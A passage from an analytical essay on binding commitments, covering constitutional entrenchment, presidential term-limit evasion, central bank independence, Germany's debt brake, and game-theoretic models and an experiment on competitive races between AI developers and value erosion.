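It is easier to see who pays for a rule and who benefits. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. The voters gave up money they could have spent on themselves, and later residents inherited the fund, so the rule easily meets Madison's standard that inherited burdens should not exceed inherited benefits. By contrast, the Illinois constitution of 1970 forbids the state to reduce its employees' pension benefits, but the clause did not make governments set aside enough money to pay for them. Over the following decades they paid too little into the pension funds, and in 2015 the state's supreme court struck down an attempt to cut the benefits. Retired teachers can fairly say they earned their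 pensions, but much of the bill has gone to taxpayers who were children, or not yet born, when the teachers did the work.

Consent can also justify an inherited rule, but how strongly a rule's survival indicates consent depends on how easily people could have changed it. If a simple majority can repeal a rule, its survival suggests that no majority badly wants it gone. If repeal takes two thirds, the rule can survive even when 65 per cent of legislators oppose it. Amending Japan's constitution requires two thirds of each house and then a referendum, and nobody amended it in its first seventy-five years. That may show that the Japanese came to accept a document that foreigners had drafted, but the constitution would also have stayed the same if a bare majority had wanted changes the whole time.

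In 1983 Irish voters added a clause to the constitution protecting the right to life of the unborn, with about two thirds in favour. In 2018 about two thirds voted to remove it. Nobody under 52 at the time of the repeal had been old enough to vote in 1983. Amending the constitution requires only a majority in parliament and a majority in a referendum, so the voters of 1983 could not bind later voters once most of those voters opposed the clause. But the repeal took thirty-five years, and it came too late for women who had needed an abortion in the meantime.

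Easy amendment has a drawback, however. Elster remarked that framers who try to stop a constitution from becoming a suicide pact may make it less effective at preventing suicide. Canada's constitution deals with this by making some rights easier to set aside than others. Parliament and the provincial legislatures can declare that a law applies despite certain rights, including freedom of religion and equality before the law, but each declaration lapses after five years unless renewed. Quebec made one in 2019 for a law that bars many public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work, and renewed it in 2024. This power does not cover the right to vote or the rule that elections must take place at least every five years, so a majority cannot use it to cancel the election at which voters might replace it. Legislatures may sit longer only in a war or insurrection, and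 only if two thirds of their members agree.

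## Do entrenched rules hold when those in power want to break them?

Canada's two-thirds rule works only if a prime minister who has a bare majority, commands the army and badly wants to stay in office accepts that he has lost the vote. Ulysses could rely on a crew who could not hear the Sirens to keep him tied to the mast, but a country has nobody outside its own politics to hold its rulers to the constitution. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asked why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit on fighting a war that he and most of the country consider vital.

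Lawyers usually answer that courts will make a ruler obey the rules. Levinson, a law professor, replies that this only moves the question to why the people who command soldiers obey judges, who command none. Thomas Hobbes said in 1651 that a ruler's promise to himself does not bind him, and Schelling later said the same of private vows. Madison was almost as pessimistic about bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers". He warned Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion frightened both the people and the government, no written ban would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment.

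Madison relied instead on the structure of government, which can give power to people whose own interests lead them to defend liberty. This works only if those people keep wanting what the founders wanted and the arrangement that gives them power survives attempts to change it. Levinson complains that Madison never explained why it would survive, and he finds the same gap in modern social science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, argue that British elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to make their promises of redistribution believable, since they could have broken a promise once the protests ended. Levinson asks why they could not have taken back the vote just as easily.

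### What takes the place of the rope

Levinson's own answer draws on several mechanisms from economics and political science, including coordination. Suppose a president loses an election and orders officials to keep him in office. An official who refuses along with most of her colleagues gains 5, because the president falls. If she refuses and most of them obey, she loses 10. If p is the chance that enough others refuse, she will refuse only if 5p − 10(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed two thirds. Two officials who both detest the president may therefore obey him because each doubts the other. A constitution that fixes the day his term ends gives them all the same reason to refuse on the same day, and each knows that the others know it. A rule that he must govern in the public interest doesn't help them coordinate in this way.

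A rule can also survive because parties expect to take turns in power. Suppose a governing party would gain 3 by filling the courts with loyalists, but would lose 10 if it were later in opposition without independent judges. It is better off leaving the courts alone if it thinks its chance of losing power is above 30 per cent. A party that expects to govern indefinitely does not have this reason to hold back.

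A government's reputation with lenders can also restrain it, but sometimes only weakly. Levinson cites the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who found that reputation had not stopped English kings from seizing property and defaulting on loans. Lenders came to trust the state only after the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control of the state's finances. Levinson notes that this still leaves unexplained why Parliament wanted to protect creditors.

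Institutions also gain defenders as they age. Parties organise themselves around an electoral system, advocacy groups hire lawyers who know how to win in a particular court, and exporters who profit from a trade treaty spend money defending it. People who have gained the vote rarely support politicians who would take it away. A new institution has few such defenders. In 1801 the Federalists, who had just lost the presidency and Congress, passed a law creating new federal judgeships and filled them with their own supporters. Jefferson's party repealed the law the following year.

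Levinson suggests that procedures last longer than policies because it is less certain who will lose from them. Fierce support doesn't explain the difference, since homeowners defend a tax break as fiercely as parties defend an electoral system. But a tax has obvious losers, while a court or a legislature makes many decisions over many years, so a group that loses today may win tomorrow. If he is right, rules should be weakest when a powerful group is certain to lose from them.

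Josh Chafetz, another law professor, argues that this account leaves out people who obey a constitution because they believe they have a moral duty to accept the community's decisions. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a stable democracy, where duty and self-interest usually lead people to act the same way.

### How long constitutions last

Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire after nineteen years. Only about half last longer than that, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, puts the average life since 1789 at 17 years. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to an article in The Local about a later study by Ginsburg and Melton.

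Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) dated the birth and death of constitutions around the world and estimated what raises or lowers the risk of replacement. They found that wars and other crises raise it, and they treat the ambition of presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat. The risk is lower when many groups take part in the drafting, the text is detailed, and people can amend it without great difficulty. The first two features fit Levinson's mechanisms, since a constitution that many groups helped to write has more defenders, and a detailed text makes a violation easier to recognise. Flexibility instead helps because a constitution that cannot adjust, as Ginsburg and Melton put it, "will force its subjects to replace it".

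They give Norway's constitution of 1814 as an example. A vote on a proposed amendment has to wait until after the next general election, but Norwegians have used the procedure often. The American constitution, the oldest national one still in force, is a counterexample. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) quotes their view that a small group of men defied their mandate by adopting it, that it is not very detailed, and that it is "exceedingly hard to change".

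One exception does not refute the statistical link between detailed constitutions and longer survival, but the link may not be causal. A country whose factions can work together to write a detailed text may be more peaceful to begin with. A constitution can also survive without being obeyed. North Korea's 1972 constitution promises freedom of speech, which its people do not have, and it has outlasted the constitutions of many countries where people do.

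A constitution's flexibility is hard to measure. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton argue that a country's amendment culture, meaning its shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, is a better predictor than its formal procedure of how often it amends its constitution. They measure this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution. One ranking described in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts Germany and Japan together in the group of constitutions that are hardest to amend. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan left its constitution unchanged for decades.

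In a book reviewed on the law blog Balkinization (2020), the legal scholar Richard Albert objects to this measure, which uses a past rate of change as a stand-in for culture. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so by this measure Americans had a culture hostile to amendment. But the Articles required every state to agree, and several attempts failed because one or two states refused. The old rule may therefore have produced the record that Ginsburg and Melton count as culture. Their result is good evidence that the number of votes formally required is a poor predictor of change, but it does not show that the number is irrelevant.

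### Presidents at the end of their terms

A presidential term limit is a hard test for any theory of why people obey constitutions. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* (2011) describes such limits as precommitments that restrict a political community's ability to keep a popular leader. The limits are usually clearly worded, which helps opponents coordinate. But they always work against the sitting president, who controls the government.

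Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, identified 234 occasions after 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's final term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit. They estimate that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to do so, or about half outside the strongest democracies. All 60 attempts relied on a legal argument or procedure rather than simply ignoring the constitution, and 40 succeeded.

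| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting terms again | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the outgoing president hopes to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Strict amendment rules did little to stop presidents who controlled their countries' politics. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in each chamber of parliament and then a referendum to change its presidential term limit. In 2015 Paul Kagame's supporters won both stages overwhelmingly, with more than 98 per cent of the vote in the referendum. In 2018 China's legislature removed the country's presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to two.

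Courts did little better at stopping presidents from staying in power. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded, blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010 after letting him amend the constitution to win a second. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped in about 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Public resistance defeated most of the amendments that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his amendment the day before its introduction, when he realised that parliament might defeat it.

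An amendment is easy to resist because it takes time, happens in public and has a set date for parliament's vote. This is the strongest argument here for making constitutions formally hard to amend. A demanding procedure may not stop a president by itself, but it gives the opposition time to organise and something definite to oppose. A friendly court, however, can reinterpret a term limit in an afternoon, which may be part of the reason why presidents who used courts to get around term limits failed only once.

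The survey cannot show how many presidents a term limit deters. Some who left without trying to stay would have done so even if there had been no limit, while others may have privately concluded that they lacked the votes. The success rates are also weak evidence of which method works best, because presidents choose their method. All 16 who tried to abolish the limit succeeded, but only four of the 15 who sought one more term did. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that the presidents who tried abolition were the most powerful.

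Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, propose making leaders sit out a term instead of banning them for life. They argue that a would-be authoritarian is more likely to comply with this weaker limit because he can hope to return. The gap also gives other politicians time to build support. A lifetime ban like the American one takes away his reason to leave quietly. The drawback of a temporary limit is that he may come back, and he has good reason to look for a successor he can control in the meantime.

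### Rights with organised defenders

The same question arises for constitutional rights, which governments have promised in growing numbers. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg report on the blog Summary, Judgment that between 1946 and 2016 the number of rights in a country's constitution rose from four to 24 at the tenth percentile of countries and from 38 to 62 at the ninetieth.

Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested whether governments respect political rights more once these are in the constitution. In a later book, they extended the work to eight rights. They found that countries that entrenched freedom of religion, the right to unionise or the right to form political parties tended to respect these rights better, but found no such link for free speech, the ban on torture, freedom of movement, education or healthcare.

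Their explanation is that people exercise the first group of rights through organisations. A church or a union has members, money and a reason to fight for its survival. A single person beaten by the police may have to put more into a campaign than she can hope to gain from it. They add that organisations can use a constitution even where judges are not independent, because governments that want to look law-abiding find it awkward when a large group points out a violation. Still, dedicated organisations cannot always stop a determined government.

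Comparing many countries is better for this purpose than studying a few famous cases, since countries with equally generous lists of rights and similar courts can behave very differently. But the comparison doesn't settle whether writing down a right leads governments to respect it, because strong unions, for example, may persuade a government both to write down a right to unionise and to respect it. Many countries also adopted new rights in the 1990s, just as dictatorships were ending, which should make constitutional rights of every kind look effective. The absence of any visible benefit for free speech or the ban on torture is therefore stronger evidence that those rights had little effect on average, though the average could hide countries where they made a difference.

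### Central banks and the inflation temptation

Many governments have tried to bind themselves against the temptation to abandon an announced policy by handing control of interest rates to an independent central bank. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the underlying problem with a flood plain. A government may sincerely say that it will not build dams there, but people know it will protect them once they have built houses, so they build.

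Inflation works the same way. Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what firms and unions expected is worth 4 to a government, because it briefly creates jobs, and that inflation of π per cent does harm of π²/2. If everyone expects stable prices, the government gains 16 − 8 = 8 by producing 4 per cent inflation. Firms and unions can foresee this, so they set prices and wages for 4 per cent. The government's best choice is still to produce 4 per cent, because stable prices would cause a slump with a harm of 16. The country ends up with 4 per cent inflation, no extra jobs and a loss of 8. It would have lost nothing if the government had been able to bind itself to stable prices.

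A government that cares about its reputation might keep a promise of low inflation without being bound to. If a single surprise made people expect 4 per cent inflation for ever, the government would gain 8 once and lose 8 in every later year. It would keep its promise only if it gave each year more than half the weight of the year before. A government with less than an even chance of surviving the year has little reason to give the next year that much weight. So although the prospect of losing power gives a party a reason to protect independent courts, it makes the party's promises about inflation less reliable.

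The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In this example, a banker who gives inflation twice the weight the public does would produce 2 per cent inflation, and the public's loss from inflation would be 2 instead of 8. But she would also do less to soften a recession than the public would like.

At first sight, the evidence favours central bank independence. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and inflation of about 3 per cent a year, while countries with the least independent banks, such as Spain and New Zealand, had more than 7 per cent. Independence had no clear connection with growth or unemployment.

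But data from sixteen or so countries cannot show whether central bank independence caused low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both came from a financial sector that opposed inflation and had the political strength to protect the bank. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the bank's governor predicted inflation much better. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower interest rates, and official inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. The energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for part of that, but inflation was far lower in other countries that import energy.

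The US Federal Reserve also rests on an ordinary statute. Its seven governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause", which the statute does not define. During 2025 Donald Trump repeatedly demanded much lower interest rates and talked of dismissing the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. In April, after one of these attacks, investors sold American shares, bonds and dollars. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

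In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. She denied it and sued. No president had dismissed a governor for cause before. The lower courts kept her in office, and the Supreme Court let her stay until it heard the case in January 2026. That same month Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He said this happened because the Fed had refused to follow the president's preferences on interest rates. All the living former chairs condemned the investigation, and Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that considers Fed nominees, said he would oppose any nominee until the matter was settled.

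The Fed fared better than other agencies, and its statute alone does not explain why. Congress had given members of the National Labor Relations Board similar protection, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove one of them while her case continued. The Court said its reasoning did not necessarily extend to the Fed, which it called "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". The justices appealed to history, but the Fed also has defenders that a labour board lacks. Holders of government bonds lose money if investors stop expecting low inflation, and bond prices react within minutes.

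Fixed terms still have two weaknesses. If a court lets a president decide what counts as cause, any president willing to make an accusation can remove a governor early. A president can also change the central bank by waiting for seats to open and filling them through the procedure set out in the statute. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Stephen Miran as a governor, and he took unpaid leave from his job as Trump's chief economic adviser rather than resigning. At his first meeting he voted for a larger interest rate cut and was outvoted eleven to one. In January 2026 Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, whose term as chair was due to end that May. Long, overlapping terms slow this process but don't prevent it.

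### The German debt brake

In 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up public debt, Germany's two largest political groups used their combined two-thirds majority to put a limit on borrowing into the Basic Law, the country's constitution. This "debt brake" caps the federal government's deficit at 0.35 per cent of GDP in a normal year, after adjusting for the state of the economy. It took full effect for the federal government in 2016 and barred the states from running any such deficit from 2020. In a natural disaster or other emergency beyond the government's control, a majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can suspend the cap if they also adopt a repayment plan.

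Germany's public debt fell from about 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019. The constitutional debt brake deserves only part of the credit, because interest rates were very low and the economy was growing. Critics blamed it for neglected railways and bridges. Until 2020, though, governments had little reason to break the rule, so those years show little about whether it could restrain a government that wanted to.

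The Bundestag suspended Germany's constitutional cap on borrowing from 2020 to 2022, citing the pandemic. The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals that took office in December 2021 moved €60 billion of unused permission for emergency borrowing into a climate fund, to spend in later years when the cap would apply again. It booked the borrowing to an emergency year. Members of the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer. The court ruled that the government had not shown how the climate spending related to the pandemic, and that it could not save emergency borrowing for ordinary years.

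The ruling shows how a rigid rule encourages evasion. The coalition was far short of the two-thirds majority it needed to change the cap, but an ordinary majority could decide what counted as an emergency and in which year to record a debt. In Halac and Yared's model of a cap with an escape clause, somebody other than the spender checks whether the emergency is real. In Germany the majority that wanted the money certified its own emergency, and outsiders reviewed that decision only because an organised opposition went to court. Term limits have the same weakness, since presidents who lack the votes to abolish them can still argue about when the counting starts.

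The German government could amend the constitutional debt brake when the opposition also wanted the money. In 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Christian Democrats helped the government amend the Basic Law to exempt a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. They refused to do the same for climate spending. In November 2024 the governing coalition collapsed in a quarrel over borrowing, and the Christian Democrats, under Friedrich Merz, campaigned on keeping the debt brake.

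Merz won the election of 23 February 2025. Five days later Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the White House, and many Germans doubted that the United States would still defend Europe. In early March, Merz and the Social Democrats agreed to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake. The Bundestag passed an amendment on 18 March with the support of the Greens, and the upper house approved it three days later. Defence and some related security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, or roughly €43 billion a year, no longer counts towards the cap. The amendment also allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure over twelve years and let the states run a small deficit.

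The brake arguably did what it was meant to do. It forced a wide coalition to agree in public before the country borrowed more, and when the danger looked grave enough the coalition formed within weeks. But the party that had defended the brake in court also gave it up as soon as it was about to govern. The Christian Democrats had a strong interest in the limit while their rivals held the budget and a weaker one afterwards. Levinson's account of repeated exchange would predict this shift in a party that cared more about the next four years than about its next spell in opposition. The danger was real, but it explains the defence exemption far better than the infrastructure fund, part of which the Greens obtained for climate spending in return for their votes.

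Merz also had to hurry because amending the constitution takes two thirds of both houses, and the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left party together held more than a third of the seats in the newly elected Bundestag. He would have needed votes from one of them, and either could have demanded concessions or refused. So the old Bundestag, including members whom voters had just removed, passed the amendment a week before the new one convened. The Constitutional Court declined to stop it. The change now has the same protection as the rule it loosened. A later majority that thinks unlimited borrowing for defence is a mistake can spend less, but it will need two thirds of both houses to restore the cap.

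## Why is competition harder to bind against than temptation?

Germany first loosened its debt brake for its armed forces. A limit on one country's military budget does not limit its enemies' budgets, so keeping the limit can leave the country worse off than if it had never adopted it. Ulysses was binding himself against temptation, and having himself tied to the mast neither changed the Sirens' song nor gave another captain an advantage over him.

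Competitive pressure pushes people to drop a burdensome practice because rivals who drop it gain an advantage. People now worry about it most in artificial intelligence, where several companies are racing to build systems whose dangers their own leaders have publicly described.

### One developer at the mast

Suppose two companies are developing powerful AI systems. Each can be careful, testing every system thoroughly before building on it, or hurry. The invented numbers below show what each company gains.

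| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 4 |
| **Developer hurries** | Developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

Each developer gains 1 by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't hurry, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither hurried. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

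Now suppose one developer irrevocably binds itself to being careful. Its rival still does better by hurrying, so the bound developer gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Schelling's general gains by burning his bridges because doing so gives the enemy a reason to leave him alone, whereas the developer's commitment gives its rival no reason to change what it does.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three things that affect how fast an AI firm moves: how heavily it discounts the future, how much of the danger it creates falls on others, and how much it wants to beat its rivals. A firm can bind itself against its own impatience, as a saver does, but if it binds itself against its desire to win, a rival may win instead.

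| Arrangement | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No binding | 1 each | Nothing |
| One developer binds itself to be careful | 0 for that developer, 4 for its rival | A rule that it cannot quietly drop |
| One developer promises to be careful as long as its rival is | 3 each | A promise the rival believes, and a way to see what the rival does in time to respond |
| Both bind themselves and an outsider enforces the deal | 3 each | An enforcer whom both accept, who can detect hurrying and impose a large enough penalty |

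### Promises that depend on the rival

A conditional promise works because it changes the choice the rival faces. If the rival believes the promise and cannot hurry unseen, its payoff is 3 for being careful and 1 for hurrying, so it will be careful.

Whether the promise works depends on how likely the rival thinks it is to be sincere and how likely hurrying is to be noticed. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the developer being sincere, and d the probability that a sincere developer would notice the rival hurrying in time to hurry too. A careful rival gets 3 if the promise is sincere and 0 if it is false, so it expects 3p. A rival that hurries gets 4 if the promise is sincere and nobody notices, and 1 otherwise. Being careful is better for the rival only if p × d is greater than one third. If p and d are both 0.6, their product is 0.36 and the promise works. If both are 0.5, their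 product is 0.25 and the promise fails, although a value of 0.5 for either one would be enough if the other were 1.

The developer also has to keep its word when it could get 4 by breaking it. Like the army with Schelling's recruit, the rival has its own reason to enforce the promise, and it can do so by hurrying in turn. If the two face the same choice every year, a developer that breaks the promise gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the promise is therefore better for any developer that gives each year more than a third of the weight of the year before. But a race may end, and a developer that expects to win for good this year would not face those later losses.

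### Binding together

Joint binding does not depend on anyone's patience. Suppose each developer deposits 2 with an outsider and forfeits the money if an inspector catches it hurrying. If the inspector catches every violation, hurrying against a careful rival brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for being careful. If the inspector catches only half, the average penalty falls to 1, which just cancels the gain from hurrying, so the deposit has to be larger than 2. Every serious competitor also has to join, because a third developer outside the deal could hurry while the other two were careful.

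Companies in one country can enforce a contract in court, but no court can compel states to keep their agreements, which creates what political scientists call a commitment problem. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country could then use its added strength to make fresh demands.

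Assadi considers some remedies. Environmental economists have proposed that countries deposit large sums as security when they sign a climate treaty, and the same could apply to peace treaties. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build machines that enforce an agreement automatically, but each side would then have to trust the other's engineering. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads correctly but passed fake ones as real. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material, which would have let a state take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

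Rivals can also agree to share the prize, which leaves less to race for. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a pact in which firms promise beforehand to share any enormous profits from AI. In its model, when no firm has a clear lead, there is often a version of the pact that guarantees full safety in theory and raises every firm's expected payoff. Sharing also works in the two-developer example if a hurried winner has to hand 1.5 of its 4 to the loser. Hurrying against a careful rival then brings 2.5, less than the 3 from being careful too, and being careful against a hurried rival brings 1.5, more than the 1 from hurrying too. Profits may be easier to audit than carefulness, but somebody still has to make the winner pay, and the winner may by then be very powerful.

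### When the race endangers the racers

In the example, one developer can't end the race by binding itself to be careful, because its rival would get 4 by hurrying and only 3 by being careful too. Suppose instead that hurrying is so dangerous that a developer who hurries past a careful rival can expect only 2, because a disaster might ruin it too. If both developers are hurrying, neither gains by becoming careful alone, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. But a developer can now end the race by visibly binding itself, because its rival prefers 3 to 2. If the developer isn't sure whether its rival expects 4 or 2 from hurrying, binding itself is worth the risk when the chance that it is 2 exceeds one third.

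In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms. Advancing the technology raises a firm's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot start again. While the risk is low, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high relative to the gain from going further, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

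If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If they are slow enough to see it, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. The race also always ends in disaster if trust is too low, meaning that each firm strongly suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Quicker detection can even do harm at moderate trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

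*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is great enough, firms that care only about profit can keep to the pace of safety research without government intervention. This fits Schelling's older idea that rivals may restrain themselves when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. If the danger is small, firms race, and at intermediate levels they may do either. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

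Other writers disagree about the payoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of disaster and makes opponents more likely to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The disagreement depends largely on whether one competitor's restraint lowers the danger. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, holding back saves nobody, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

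### More entrants, more risk

When there are many competitors, each can more easily believe that its own restraint makes no difference. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

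The incentive to skimp on safety for speed grows with the number of competitors. Suppose, as a simplification, that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms moves 10 per cent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a relative gain of just under 5 per cent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, a relative gain of almost 9 per cent. Skimping on safety lowers the expected value of the prize by the same proportion in both cases.

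In the Chicago model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, and there is a 0.3 chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 300 for every firm. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But a firm that lets a rival win expects −90, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms would be affected whether or not they took part, so they may as well hope to be the one that wins. If nobody built AGI, each firm would get 0, which is better than either payoff.

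One-sided commitments work better in the model than in the two-developer example. If one company can convincingly commit itself to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too. Firms in the model can choose any speed, whereas the developers in the example have only two, so a rival that no longer has to go as fast to win may give up some speed for safety. How much a company loses by committing alone therefore depends on whether its rivals use their advantage to win by more or to be safer.

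These conclusions depend on strong assumptions in the model. One is that the first firm to build AGI gains enormous value, which would be less true if others caught up within months. Another is that firms must choose between speed and safety, although testing sometimes improves a product. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers could make the race safer in some conditions, but a merger would also put a powerful technology in fewer hands.

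### A race in the laboratory

Models rest on assumptions about how competitors reason, but an experiment can show what people do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 against 1 when the opponent chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

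Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

They had preregistered predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a separate test of players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The rules of the game may help to explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. Playing Unsafe in just one round wins the race outright. Even with the 90 per cent maximum, that one round adds only a 10 per cent risk, so the player can expect about 99 points.

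The findings about lagging players come from later, exploratory analysis. A player's choice was most clearly linked to the opponent's previous move. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that means the chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 50 to about 65 per cent.

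The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, and each step ahead cut them by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimates instead link a lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

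The experiment resembles AI development in its basic trade-off and in letting players react to each other, but it differs in ways that matter for binding. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas people fear that AI could harm everyone. Players could see each other's choices and accumulated risk, which rival laboratories mostly cannot. Every player had an opponent, so we cannot tell from the study how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. And the players were individuals risking small sums, with no customers, boards or regulators. The safest conclusion is that people respond to an opponent's recklessness with their own, which is also why a conditional promise can work.

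### Value erosion

A race for AGI might last years, but competition can also change a whole way of life over centuries. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued that past progress from evolution and technology does not guarantee more. He pointed out that the past record may partly be luck, since observers exist only on planets where life did well. He also argued that competition could stop rewarding what people value.

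One of Bostrom's scenarios concerns uploads, copies of human minds that run on computers. They find it efficient to hire specialised software for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually displace those who prefer to think for themselves. In the end, a rich and intricate society might contain no conscious beings. In another scenario, consciousness survives, but humour, love, art and games disappear because endless dull work earns more. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but he argued that if competition leads that way by default, the only remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

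Allan Dafoe called such a process value erosion, the gradual loss of what people care about because competition rewards those who give it up. In *AI Governance* (2020), he extended the familiar worry about safety to every other value. If upholding a value reduces performance and competition is intense enough, decision-makers have a reason to sacrifice it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that once one group finds a more effective way of doing things, everyone else has to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

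Assadi's historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Even a slow process could be decisive. If two groups start at the same size and one grows half a per cent a year faster, it is twelve times as large after five centuries. A band that had vowed never to farm would have been in the same position as the careful developer, because keeping the vow would have meant losing its land.

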